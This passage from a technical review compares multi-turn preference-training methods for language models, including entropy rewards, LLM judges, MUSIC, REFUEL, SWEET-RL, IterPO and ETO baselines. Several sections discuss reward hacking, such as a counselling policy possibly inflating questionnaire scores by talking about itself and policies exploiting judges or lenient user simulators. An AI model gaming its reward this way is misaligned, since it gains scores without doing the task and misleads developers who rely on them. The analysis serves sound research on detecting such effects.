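Here p(r) is film r's share of all the recommendations, weighted so that higher places on a list count for more. Without the weights, the entropy H is 2.32 bits if all five lists contain the same films and 4.64 bits if no film appears twice. The reward for a reply is how much H falls after the user responds. In one example, a language-model judge gave two replies similar scores for interactivity, 0.9 and 0.8, but one reduced H by 1.73 bits and the other by 0.73.

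To build DPO pairs, the software samples two replies at each turn, simulates the rest of the conversation from each and chooses the reply with the higher reward. If the rewards are equal, it chooses the first reply. In the Lisbon example, this rule would label one of conversations B and C as better only because it was sampled first.

The researchers compared their reward with that of CollabLLM, an earlier method that rewards correct recommendations and interactivity and penalises length. They kept the same pairs of replies and changed only the labels. For two datasets, the table gives the percentage of simulated conversations in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model recommended the right film.

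| Labels for DPO | INSPIRED | ReDial |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.5 | 25.4 |
| CollabLLM's reward | 26.6 | 30.0 |
| Entropy drop after one turn | 27.9 | 31.6 |
| Entropy drop by the end of the conversation | 27.0 | 32.8 |

The gains over CollabLLM's reward are clearer on ReDial than on INSPIRED, where they are about the size of the variation between runs. The entropy labels have the practical advantage that they can be computed without knowing the right film. But entropy measures confidence rather than accuracy, so a question that makes the assistant settle on the wrong kind of film also receives a reward. The signal may also be noisy, since entropy fell by an average of only 0.04 bits per turn across 300 conversations between people.

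### How well models judge conversations

Nobody can write down the correct path for most conversations, so a model has to judge them. It can score each one separately or compare two at a time, and *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) sets up tests of both. Scoring six conversations separately takes six judgements, while comparing every pair takes 15, or 30 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

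*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of conversations about research papers and financial reports. One conversation in each pair contained a single planted flaw, such as contradicting an earlier answer or forgetting an instruction. Judges got credit only if they picked the better conversation, found the flawed turn and named the type of flaw. Their ratings, on a chess-style scale, ranged from 762 to 1,959. These ratings imply that on a pair the lowest-rated judge had a 50% chance of getting right, the highest-rated judge would succeed 99.9% of the time. The judge used for LLM-jp-4, gpt-oss-120b, was among the weakest, though for LLM-jp-4 it scored replies separately. The judges' rankings for comparing conversations and for scoring them were similar but not identical, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

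Judges also did better on conversations they had written. GPT-5.5 ranked second on its own conversations and seventh on those Claude Opus 4.7 generated. Opus 4.7 ranked third on its own and eleventh on GPT-5.5's. This is a concern for any pipeline that uses the same model to generate and judge conversations.

Results from Tang and colleagues also support a minimum gap. The pairs that judges found hardest had the most labelling errors. A small judge model fine-tuned on the hardest fifth of the pairs scored less than half as well as one fine-tuned on the same number of pairs from the easiest 60%.

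Model judges' agreement with people is moderate to good. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to act as caregivers, a model judge gave the same verdict as most of the human raters in 81.3% of 400 comparisons. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, the judge agreed with people on 41 (72%) of the 57 pairs for which people had a preference.

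Coherence across a whole conversation seems harder to judge. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) compared a judge with human ratings of 360 conversations with coding agents. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. The judge still put 84.3% of pairs of systems in the right order for coherence, because averaging over many conversations removes some of its errors. The label on a single preference pair isn't averaged this way, so a judge that ranks systems accurately can still mislabel many pairs.

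Conversation length can reverse a judge's preference. In *TIDES* (2026), on dialogues with several speakers, Claude Opus 4.6 preferred a fine-tuned model in 72.5% of single-turn comparisons but the original model in 67.5% of five-turn comparisons. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) also warns that judgements become less reliable when conversations are so long that models overlook information in the middle.

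### Teaching a reward model about earlier turns

A trained reward model takes less compute to run than a large prompted judge, but it is limited by its training pairs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that most preference datasets contain single exchanges or conversations that differ only in the final turn. Suppose the model's score for a conversation is g(history) + q(last reply, history). The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so when both conversations share a history, g cancels, just as the partition function does in DPO. Training on these pairs therefore doesn't constrain g, and the model can give a consistent conversation and a self-contradictory one almost any relative score.

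MUSIC adds pairs that differ over several turns:

1. The software cuts an existing conversation off after a random number of turns and makes two copies.
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro continues both for up to five turns, playing the user and the assistant.
3. In the chosen copy, the assistant answers the user normally.
4. In the rejected copy, it invents a related but different request at every turn and answers that instead. The invented request does not stay in the transcript, so the reader sees fluent answers that miss the point.

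Li and colleagues added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 existing ones and trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model. To test it, they had an assistant write two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns, and continued with the reply the reward model scored highest. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting conversations to those selected by a reward model trained only on the original pairs, and the advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. Accuracy on RewardBench, which mostly tests judgements of single replies, rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.5%.

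These results are weaker evidence about judging whole conversations than they may appear. At each turn of the test, the candidates share a history and differ only in the final reply, so the reward model never has to choose between conversations with different histories. The benefit could also come from Gemini's writing or from the additional data, because Li and colleagues did not train a comparison model on 31,000 extra last-turn pairs written by Gemini. Both reward models trained for the same number of steps, with the baseline training on each pair about 2.2 times and the MUSIC model about 1.5 times. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the new pairs, played the user in the test and chose the winners, so the results could reflect the kind of self-preference that Tang and colleagues measured.

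A reward model that selects well among a few candidates may fail under stronger optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) finds that policies still exploit reward models in multi-turn training.

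## Does the model need to train on its own fresh conversations?

With a judge and a rule for forming pairs, developers can collect one set of conversations and train on it once. They can also let the trained model hold new conversations, judge those and train again. This keeps the training histories close to the ones the policy now produces, but it requires new generation and judging every time. The loop looks like this:

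```
policy    ← fine-tuned starting model
reference ← policy
for each round:
    generate conversations with the current policy and a user or simulator
    judge the conversations
    form preference pairs
    policy    ← policy trained on the pairs, with a penalty for leaving reference
    reference ← starting model (fixed) or newly trained policy (moving)
return the policy that does best on held-out tasks
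```

Gao et al. and Baruch et al. train each round of the loop only on the newest conversations, while Xiong et al. add each round's pairs to a growing dataset. Xiong et al. also recommend making the two conversations in a pair less alike, for example by sampling one from an older checkpoint or adjusting the temperature.

"On-policy" training can refer to any of three choices:

- Whose histories: the assistant's earlier turns can come from a stored dataset or from the current policy.
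- Whose replies: the replies that the judge compares can also come from either source. ACT starts from stored histories but puts the policy's own replies into the pairs.
- How many rounds: a policy can write all its own data for a single round, or train for several rounds on data that is partly old. ETO does the latter, since it reuses the same expert demonstrations in every round.

### Histories and replies in the REFUEL experiments

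Gao and colleagues come closest to varying these choices one at a time. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model playing the user and an existing reward model as the judge. The opening prompts came from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks and general chat. To test the results, they had each trained model hold five-turn conversations starting from 500 new prompts, and GPT-4 compared these with the untrained model's conversations at every turn.

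The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, averaged over the five turns. REBEL is the single-turn regression loss that REFUEL's loss is based on, and RLOO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each sample's reward with those of the other samples.

| Histories | Compared replies | What the reward covers | DPO | REBEL | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Stored | Up to the compared reply | 45.8 | 46.7 | 46.4 |
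| Stored | Policy's own | Up to the compared reply | 51.6 | 51.5 | 44.3 |
| Stored | Policy's own | The whole conversation | 52.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |
| Policy's own | Policy's own | Up to the compared reply | 53.7 | 54.2 | 48.0 |
| Policy's own | Policy's own | The whole conversation | – | 56.3 (REFUEL) | – |

In what Gao and colleagues call last-turn training, the reward ignores everything after the compared reply. This still trained replies at every position, because the training conversations had one to five turns. Like REFUEL, the variants that reward the whole conversation start their branches at a random turn.

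No DPO run used REFUEL's data, so REFUEL's lead of 2.6 points over the best DPO variant could come from its loss or its data. The REBEL column is more informative because its runs all use the same loss. Two changes improved the score: replacing stored histories with the policy's own, and extending the reward beyond the compared reply to the whole conversation. Each added 2.7 points on its own and 2.1 points when the other was already in place.

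Changing the source of the compared replies had a larger effect. Using the policy's own replies added 5.9 points for DPO and 4.8 for REBEL, even though the dataset of stored replies was more than three times as large (205,000 examples against 64,100). But with RLOO, the same change lowered the score by 2.1 points.

If covariate shift explains the benefit of fresh histories, the benefit should grow with the number of turns. The win rates at each turn broadly fit this prediction:

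| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, everything stored | 51.2 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 46.8 |
| DPO, stored histories, whole conversation | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 |
| DPO, own histories, up to the compared reply | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 |
| REFUEL, first round | 54.6 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 |
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 |
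| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 |

REFUEL trails two of the DPO variants at the first turn but is well ahead by the last. It also beats the much larger Llama model at the last two turns, but its average score is lower (56.6 against 61.2).

But the datasets also differed in conversation length. Among conversations with stored histories and fresh replies, about 54% had a single turn and only 3% had five. The policy's own conversations were spread evenly over the five lengths. Fresh histories therefore gave the policy more training on late turns, which could produce the same pattern without any covariate shift. Giving both datasets the same mix of lengths would show which explanation is right.

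The second round raised REFUEL's average only from 56.3 to 56.6. With 500 comparisons, a single win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so this gain could easily be chance. Gao and colleagues also increased the penalty for leaving the previous policy tenfold in that round (β went from 0.01 to 0.1), which may have limited further improvement.

### When the user's questions are written in advance

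In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues took the user's messages from existing conversations. The user asked the same questions whatever the assistant said, but the assistant still had its own earlier answers in the history. The policy generated new data for every batch of 32 examples, or several thousand times per run. GPT-4 then compared whole conversations with the untrained model's. These are the win rates with the REBEL loss on two datasets:

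| Histories | What the reward covers | Anthropic dialogues | UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Up to the compared reply | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| Policy's own | Up to the compared reply | 80.2 | 73.4 |
| Stored | The whole conversation | 78.6 | 34.4 |
| Policy's own | The whole conversation (REFUEL) | 82.8 | 79.6 |

REFUEL again comes first, by a clear margin on UltraInteract. The score of 34.4 is odd, since the same combination did well with a simulated user. RLOO fell to 33.3 on the same data, so the REBEL loss is probably not the cause. Gao and colleagues offer no explanation. This experiment has no DPO runs.

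### From stored histories to a calibrated simulator

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* makes a similar comparison using GRPO. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, learned to tutor students in mathematics and to edit documents from vague instructions. One version trained on stored histories. Another trained on fresh conversations with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that was only prompted to act as the user. For the third, the researchers first fine-tuned this user simulator to behave more realistically, which they call calibration. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs.

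| Training | Tutoring, accuracy | Editing, overlap with target text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Offline DPO, using CollabLLM's method | 82.3 ± 1.9 | 33.1 ± 0.4 |
| GRPO, stored histories | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| GRPO, fresh conversations, prompted simulator | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| GRPO, fresh conversations, calibrated simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

Fresh conversations helped in tutoring, but with the prompted simulator they made editing worse than no training. The paper reports that such simulators often accept wrong answers or give away the solution too early, so a policy can earn rewards without learning the task. With the calibrated simulator, editing scored slightly higher than with stored histories, but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

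Calibration made the training user more like the test user, because the same 235-billion-parameter Qwen model played the user in both the calibration data and the test. The paper describes calibration as matching human behaviour, but this test does not show whether the gains hold for people.

The paper also offers a theoretical argument for fresh histories. Let μ be the policy that wrote the stored conversations and ε_i the average difference between the reply probabilities of π and μ at turn i, counting from zero. If no turn's reward exceeds R_max in size, then

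|J(π) − J(μ)| ≤ R_max · Σ_(i<H) (H − i) · ε_i

Here, J is the average total reward. The factor H − i appears because a difference at turn i can affect the reward at that turn and every later one. If every ε_i equals ε, the bound over seven turns is 28 · ε · R_max, and it grows with the square of the conversation's length.

This argument is weaker than it looks. In the experiments, the reward comes only at the end, and in that case the same proof yields a bound of 7 · ε · R_max, which grows in proportion to length. The bound also applies equally to improvement and harm. A policy that gives better replies than μ at every turn also differs from μ, so a large bound isn't evidence that training on stored histories went wrong. The paper proves the same kind of bound for differences between the simulator and real users.

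### Results over several rounds

Baruch and colleagues ran Preference Tree Optimization for seven rounds. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model without instruction tuning and tested each version in 96 conversations with simulated patients. These are the average questionnaire scores:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 3.45 | 3.66 | 3.59 | 3.68 | 3.78 | 3.61 | 3.64 | 3.57 |
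| Look-ahead of five messages | 3.45 | 3.71 | 3.79 | 3.87 | 3.79 | 3.94 | 3.88 | 3.98 |

Without look-ahead, the model's score peaked at round four. Nearly two-thirds of the gain to that point came in the first round, and most of the gain was gone by round seven. The fall from 3.78 to 3.57 is only about 1.8 standard errors if the conversations are treated as independent. Round four is also the highest of seven noisy scores, so some decline after it was likely even if the model had not got worse.

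With look-ahead, the score kept rising, though unevenly. When Baruch and colleagues compared the best model of each kind, the difference in overall score was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). But at round seven the gap was 0.42, more than four standard errors. The look-ahead model's scores also varied less between patients, and its conversations were shorter, averaging 34.4 turns compared with 43.7 for the untrained model. Each setting had only one training run.

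The experiment has no comparison with a single round on seven times as much data, so some of the later gains may come from more training rather than fresher conversations.

Song and colleagues saw a clearer reversal with ETO. On the shopping and science tasks, scores rose for two rounds and declined from the third. On the household tasks, only the first round helped, and after the second and third the agent did worse than it had before any preference training. They attribute the declines to overfitting, because every round uses the same tasks and the same expert demonstrations. The household tasks are also scored only as pass or fail, which gives the agent less to learn from.

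Song and colleagues also tried training without expert demonstrations. They had an untuned Llama 2 model attempt shopping tasks and formed pairs from its attempts. Training on these pairs lowered its score from 17.9 to 12.5. Fine-tuning on its own successes raised the score to 48.4, and applying ETO after that raised it to 51.2, well short of the 67.4 that ETO reached with demonstrations. A weak model's attempts seem to make poor training pairs, even though they match the histories it produces.

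Generating new attempts throughout training does not guarantee improvement either. Song and colleagues also tried PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that works this way. It scored 64.2 on shopping, slightly above the 63.1 from supervised fine-tuning, but only 22.1 on familiar household tasks, where supervised fine-tuning scored 60.0 and ETO scored 68.6.

### Why gains stall or reverse

One reason is that the chosen and rejected examples in each pair become more similar as the model improves, because its worst attempts improve too. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied a loop in which a model writes single replies, scores them itself and trains on the best and worst with DPO. Over four rounds, the quality gap between chosen and rejected replies, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its initial size. When the two replies are nearly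 identical, the changes that DPO makes to their probabilities almost cancel.

Vanishing updates can explain why a model stops improving, but not why it gets worse. Labelling errors, which are more common when the two conversations are similar in quality, could explain the decline.

Wang and colleagues keep the chosen and rejected replies distinct by taking rejected replies from the initial model when those score lower. They also train a temporary model one step ahead and use its replies as the chosen ones when those score higher. Two rounds of this gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model a 29.4% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of single replies, compared with 19.7% for the ordinary loop with a similar amount of computation. The 2025 paper *DRIFT* takes rejected replies from real conversations in which the user was dissatisfied and samples new chosen replies from the model being trained.

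Both remedies give up some of the freshness the loop was meant to provide. Old failures may include mistakes the policy no longer makes. The policy may also learn to tell the two sources apart, as it may have done with GPT-4-turbo's continuations in the SDPO experiment.

Drift is another possible cause. With a fixed reference policy, the penalty always pulls towards the starting model. With a moving one, each round limits only the distance from the previous round. If every round finds the optimal policy for the same reward r, then

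π_m ∝ π_(m−1) · exp( r / β ), so after M rounds π_M ∝ π_0 · exp( M · r / β )

M rounds with a moving reference therefore allow as much change as one round with β divided by M. In the trip example with two possible replies and β = 1, one round raises the share of clarifying questions from 20% to 40%. The share rises to 65% after two rounds and 83% after three if the reference moves, but stays at 40% if the reference is fixed.

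More movement is useful if the reward is right. Xiong and colleagues checked their agents' mathematics answers against known solutions and found that a moving reference gave better results on problems like those in training. They expect a fixed reference to better protect the model's other abilities. Their iterative training raised a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set.

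Other developers have tried intermediate solutions. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the length-corrected win rate of ordinary iterative DPO against GPT-4.1-nano fell from 28.7% in the second round to 23.4% in the third. Using the average of all earlier models as the reference model raised the third-round result to 31.6%, and using an average with learned weights raised it to 38.8%. A stricter option is to restart training from the initial model in every round. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) did this while using DPO to train personality traits into a small Qwen model, and the traits did not grow stronger from round to round.

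Moving the reference also magnifies the judge's errors. Suppose the judge overrates replies that contain an apology by 0.5. With β = 1, one round multiplies the likelihood of such a reply, relative to an equally good one without an apology, by 1.65. After four rounds with a moving reference, the factor is 7.4. Fresh conversations do not correct the error, because the same judge scores them.

The counselling experiment was exposed to this risk because one of its two questionnaires covers whether the therapist shared its feelings and let the patient know when it was happy or sad. A policy could raise its score by talking about itself, even if that didn't help the patient stop smoking. Baruch and colleagues acknowledge that such reward hacking is possible, and report that their judge's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings.

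Similar problems appear outside dialogue. In *BideDPO* (2025), which trains an image generator, results improved for three rounds and got worse in the fourth. The paper suggests that the model had begun to fit the quirks of the automated scorer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains a model to describe the internal states of language models in words. Over up to six rounds of DPO, its descriptions recovered more of the original content, with most of the gain in the early rounds, but also became more repetitive.

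For this reason, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* picks its final model by performance on validation data instead of taking the last round, and Xiong and colleagues do the same. This protects against running too many rounds only if the resulting harm shows up in the validation score. If the judge used in training also does the validation, a policy that has learned to exploit that judge will look like the best one.

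## How multi-turn DPO performs as a baseline for other methods

Papers that propose a new way to train on conversations often compare it with a baseline called multi-turn DPO, trajectory-level DPO or ETO. The baseline usually scores above supervised fine-tuning and below the new method. The procedures used under these names vary a lot, so the meaning of this ranking depends on which one the researchers ran.

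The loss is usually the plain sum of log-ratios over a whole conversation, but some papers apply DPO only to the last reply. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) does this with school mathematics problems that GPT-4o has split into a series of messages. The chosen reply is the correct answer to the original problem, and the rejected reply is the model's own wrong answer to the split version. Both replies follow the same multi-turn history.

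The table compares four versions of whole-conversation DPO and a closely related method, KTO. KTO trains on single outputs labelled good or bad, so it needs no pairs.

| Source and baseline | Source of the assistant's turns | Pairing rule | Rounds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, ETO (the original) | Experts and the fine-tuned policy | Expert's demonstration against the policy's attempt, higher score chosen | 1 or 2 | Plain sum |
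| Shi and colleagues, DPO with noisy data | Experts and the fine-tuned policy, including garbled attempts | Expert's demonstration always chosen | 1 | Plain sum |
| *SDPO*, ETO | The fine-tuned policy | Poor conversation against a better one sampled from the start | 1 | Plain sum |
| *SWEET-RL*, Multi-Turn DPO | An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, before any task training | Two attempts at one task, higher reward chosen | 1 | Plain sum, plus a small term that keeps the chosen conversation probable |
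| *Iterative Policy Optimization*, MT-KTO | The current policy | No pairs; every reply counts as good if the conversation ended in agreement | 4 | KTO |

The policy learns mostly from experts in the original ETO but from its own better attempts in the *SDPO* version, so a method that beats one of these baselines may not beat the other.

### SWEET-RL and the ColBench tasks

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SWEET-RL*, built a benchmark called ColBench, in which an assistant works with a simulated person for up to ten rounds. It has two kinds of task:

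- Backend programming: the assistant writes a Python function of up to 50 lines from a short description that omits many details. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model plays the user. It can see a reference solution and answers questions briefly, but it does not write code. The reward is 1 if the function passes ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.
- Frontend design: the assistant writes a web page of about 100 lines. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model compares an image of each draft with the page the user has in mind and describes the differences. The reward is the similarity of the two images according to CLIP, a model that represents images as vectors.

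The 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 22.4% of the programming tasks when it could ask questions, compared with 6.9% when it had to answer immediately. *InfoPO* (2026) also uses the programming tasks but leaves out the design tasks, which require a model that can process images.

Zhou and colleagues train only on stored conversations, because collecting new ones with people can be expensive. They generated 15,000 programming conversations and 6,000 design conversations with the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. The restriction makes sense for a product with human users, but these users were simulated, so further rounds of collection were possible. As a result of the restriction, the baseline could not train on fresh conversations, unlike the iterative method of Xiong and colleagues.

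Multi-Turn DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of these conversations. SWEET-RL uses the pairs to train a critic first:

1. The critic, a second language model, reads the reference solution c as well as the conversation. The policy never sees c.
2. The critic's score for a reply of L tokens is its average log-ratio per token:

   A(s_t, y_t, c) = (1/L) · log [ π_A(y_t | s_t, c) / π_ref(y_t | s_t, c) ]

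3. Training makes the sum of these scores higher for the chosen conversation than for the rejected one, using the loss −log σ( β · Σ_chosen A − β · Σ_rejected A ).
4. At each turn of the stored conversations, the policy writes 16 candidate replies and the critic ranks them. A random reply from the top half becomes the chosen one, and a random reply from the bottom half becomes the rejected one.
5. The policy trains on these pairs with ordinary single-reply DPO.

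For the design tasks, the critic is a vision-language model with a separate scoring layer. For the programming tasks, the critic's loss is the same as the loss that whole-conversation DPO applies to the policy, apart from the division by length. Without that division, the policy wrote shorter and shorter replies, and its success rate fell to 3.6%.

The reference solution helps the critic recognise a useful question, because it contains the details that the assistant needs to find out. But it can also lead the critic to favour lucky guesses. In the Lisbon example, a critic given the dates would score a correct guess above a question. Zhou and colleagues prove that hidden information does not bias the policy gradient, because lucky and unlucky guesses average out. However, SWEET-RL trains on rankings of replies, which the proof does not cover.

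These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o for comparison. Rejection fine-tuning is supervised training on the successful conversations only. All figures are percentages except the similarity score, which has a maximum of 100.

| Model | Programming, tests passed | Programming, tasks solved | Design, similarity | Design, wins against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.2 | 22.4 | 72.4 | 33.8 |
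| Rejection fine-tuning | 40.9 | 28.2 | 75.2 | 38.6 |
| Multi-Turn DPO | 48.0 | 34.4 | 76.9 | 42.8 |
| SWEET-RL | 56.8 | 40.4 | 77.7 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 40.4 | 78.1 | 50.0 |

On programming tasks, SWEET-RL raises the success rate by 18 points and Multi-Turn DPO by 12. The 6-point difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, assuming the two results on the 1,000 test tasks are independent. On design tasks, SWEET-RL's win rate is 5.4 points higher, but this difference is less certain, with a standard error of about 3.1 points on 500 tasks. Zhou and colleagues give no results from repeated training runs, so the true uncertainty is larger.

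SWEET-RL's lead also depends on access to the hidden reference solution. Without it, SWEET-RL solved 31.2% of the programming tasks, fewer than Multi-Turn DPO. The experiment therefore supports SWEET-RL for developers who have reference solutions, but it does not show that a turn-level critic beats whole-conversation DPO without them. A fairer comparison would also include DPO on single replies labelled by a judge that can see the solution. Zhou and colleagues tried an 8-billion-parameter judge of this kind, but only to pick the best of several replies during a conversation. It helped a little, though the length and format of replies often skewed its choices.

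The ranking also depends on the amount of training data. With 3,000 samples, Multi-Turn DPO was ahead, because the critic becomes reliable only with more data.

With a 70-billion-parameter policy, the success rates were 35.0% before training, 31.9% after rejection fine-tuning, 41.8% after Multi-Turn DPO and 45.6% after SWEET-RL. The stored conversations still came from the 8-billion-parameter model, so Multi-Turn DPO trained the larger model on a smaller model's replies, while SWEET-RL had the policy write its own candidates. Gao and colleagues found that using the policy's own replies clearly improved results by itself, so some of SWEET-RL's 3.8-point lead may not come from the critic.

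### IterPO against KTO and PPO

*Iterative Policy Optimization* starts from the same concern about the cost of new conversations, but allows several rounds. Its method, IterPO, is meant for a company that deploys a model, logs a batch of conversations and retrains before the next deployment. The tests use six negotiation games, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on both sides and only one side learning. Each of the four rounds has three steps:

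1. The current policy holds 400 conversations, four in each of 100 scenarios.
2. A model learns to predict the final result from the history and a reply, which gives an estimate of the Q-value.
3. GRPO trains the policy on single replies to the logged histories, using the estimated Q-value as the reward. The policy writes eight candidates for each history, and nobody has to continue the conversation.

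The negotiation experiments have no multi-turn DPO baseline, and MT-KTO is the closest substitute. A negotiation that ends at turn τ with reward r scores 0.9^(τ−1) · r, so the same deal scores higher if it is reached sooner. All the baselines use the same four rounds and the same number of conversations per round. MT-SFT imitates the policy's messages from negotiations that ended in agreement. MT-PPO applies PPO to the logged batch without collecting new data. Single-turn GRPO works like IterPO but ignores later turns.

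The table gives average scores on new scenarios over three training runs.

| Game | No training | MT-SFT | MT-PPO | MT-KTO | Single-turn GRPO | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing items | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
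| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project terms | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

IterPO beats MT-KTO in five games and clearly loses the sixth, camping supplies. These scores come from each method's best round, chosen by its results in the training scenarios. In the final round, MT-KTO also leads on project terms, by 0.60 to 0.51. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model instead, IterPO won three games, tied two and again lost on camping supplies.

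MT-KTO had much less information to learn from than IterPO. For example, a sale at full price on turn 3 scores 0.81, and a sale at half price on turn 9 scores 0.22. IterPO learns from these scores, while MT-KTO labels every reply in both negotiations as good because both ended in a deal. Whole-conversation DPO could have learned to prefer the better deal, using pairs drawn from the four attempts at each scenario. MT-KTO's result is therefore weak evidence of how multi-turn DPO would have performed.

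The training settings also differed. MT-KTO had a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, and IterPO had none. PPO normally collects new data as the policy changes, but MT-PPO could learn only from logged replies, which may explain why it barely improved on the untrained model.

### Margins in two comparisons from 2026

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) trains on one action at a time. At each turn of an expert's conversation, the current policy generates candidate actions, and the method pairs the expert's action with a plausible wrong candidate as the rejected one. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps whole conversations but gives more weight to turns where the reference policy was uncertain. It also replaces the DPO loss with one that estimates probability ratios directly.

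Both papers include ETO as a baseline. The customer-service test has a simulated user, and the household and science tasks are the ones Song and colleagues used. The figures after ± show the variation over three runs.

| Source and test | Supervised fine-tuning | ETO | New method | Lead over ETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Yuille, customer service, 2 billion parameters | 18.0 | 28.5 ± 2.2 | 35.2 ± 1.6 | 6.7 |
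| The same, 4 billion | 20.4 | 32.6 ± 1.9 | 38.5 ± 1.4 | 5.9 |
| The same, 9 billion | 21.7 | 20.9 ± 11.8 | 41.4 ± 3.5 | 20.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, familiar household tasks, 7 billion | 70.7 | 75.0 | 75.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, new household tasks | 83.6 | 86.6 | 90.1 | 3.5 |
| The same, familiar science tasks | 71.8 | 69.1 | 72.7 | 3.6 |
| The same, new science tasks | 61.8 | 62.8 | 64.5 | 1.7 |

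The 20.5-point lead is large, but the scores behind it vary widely. Chen and Yuille attribute this variation to the high variance of learning from whole conversations. Yet ETO's scores varied by only about 2 points at the two smaller sizes, so one failed run could also explain it. For example, scores of 27.7, 27.7 and 7.3 would give exactly this mean and standard deviation, and the typical lead would then be closer to 14 points.

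Chen and Yuille gave every method the same base model and expert conversations, but their own method also rewrites the training data in several formats. Without this rewriting, their 2-billion-parameter model scored 88.0 on a tool-use benchmark and 76.6 when the test altered the tools or the format. ETO scored 85.3 and 81.3. The new method's lead on the altered tests therefore came from the rewriting, which could also be applied to whole-conversation DPO.

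In Zhao and colleagues' work, a more informative baseline is a version of their method that restores the DPO loss but keeps the turn weights. It scored 74.8, 87.3, 72.3 and 63.4 on the four tests, 0.4 to 2.8 points below the full method.

### Copied scores and unequal tuning

Researchers often save computation by copying baseline scores from earlier papers. Shi and colleagues copied six of the nine rows in their main comparison from Song and colleagues, and marked them as copied. They retrained the supervised model and ETO.

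A copied score can mislead even when it is clearly marked as copied. Song and colleagues' model improved slightly on new science tasks, to 54.3, after further fine-tuning on its own successes. But the copied 54.3 makes this extra fine-tuning look harmful when compared with the 56.0 scored by the supervised model that Shi and colleagues trained.

Retraining ETO changed its scores in both directions:

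| Test | ETO, original score | ETO, retrained | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 67.4 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| New science tasks | 65.0 | 61.1 | 61.7 |

DMPO would lead the baseline's original scores by 2.7 points on shopping and trail them by 3.3 on science. It leads the retrained baseline by 0.3 points on shopping and 0.6 on science. The comparison with the retrained baseline is fairer because both methods ran in the same setup, but the margins are tiny. With 200 shopping tasks, a 0.3-point lead is less than one additional perfect purchase.

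Differences in tuning could explain a lead of that size. Shi and colleagues searched nine values of β and ten of γ for DMPO, but describe no search for the DPO baseline. They list training and test tasks, but no separate tasks for choosing settings. Zhou and colleagues handled tuning better, using the same β and learning rate for Multi-Turn DPO and SWEET-RL and reporting that neither method was sensitive to them.

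Copying scores can also obscure where they came from. For Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues list the same science scores for supervised fine-tuning, PPO, ETO and DMPO as Shi and colleagues. Shi and colleagues had already copied the PPO score from Song and colleagues, so the result of a single experiment now appears in three papers, and readers could easily mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

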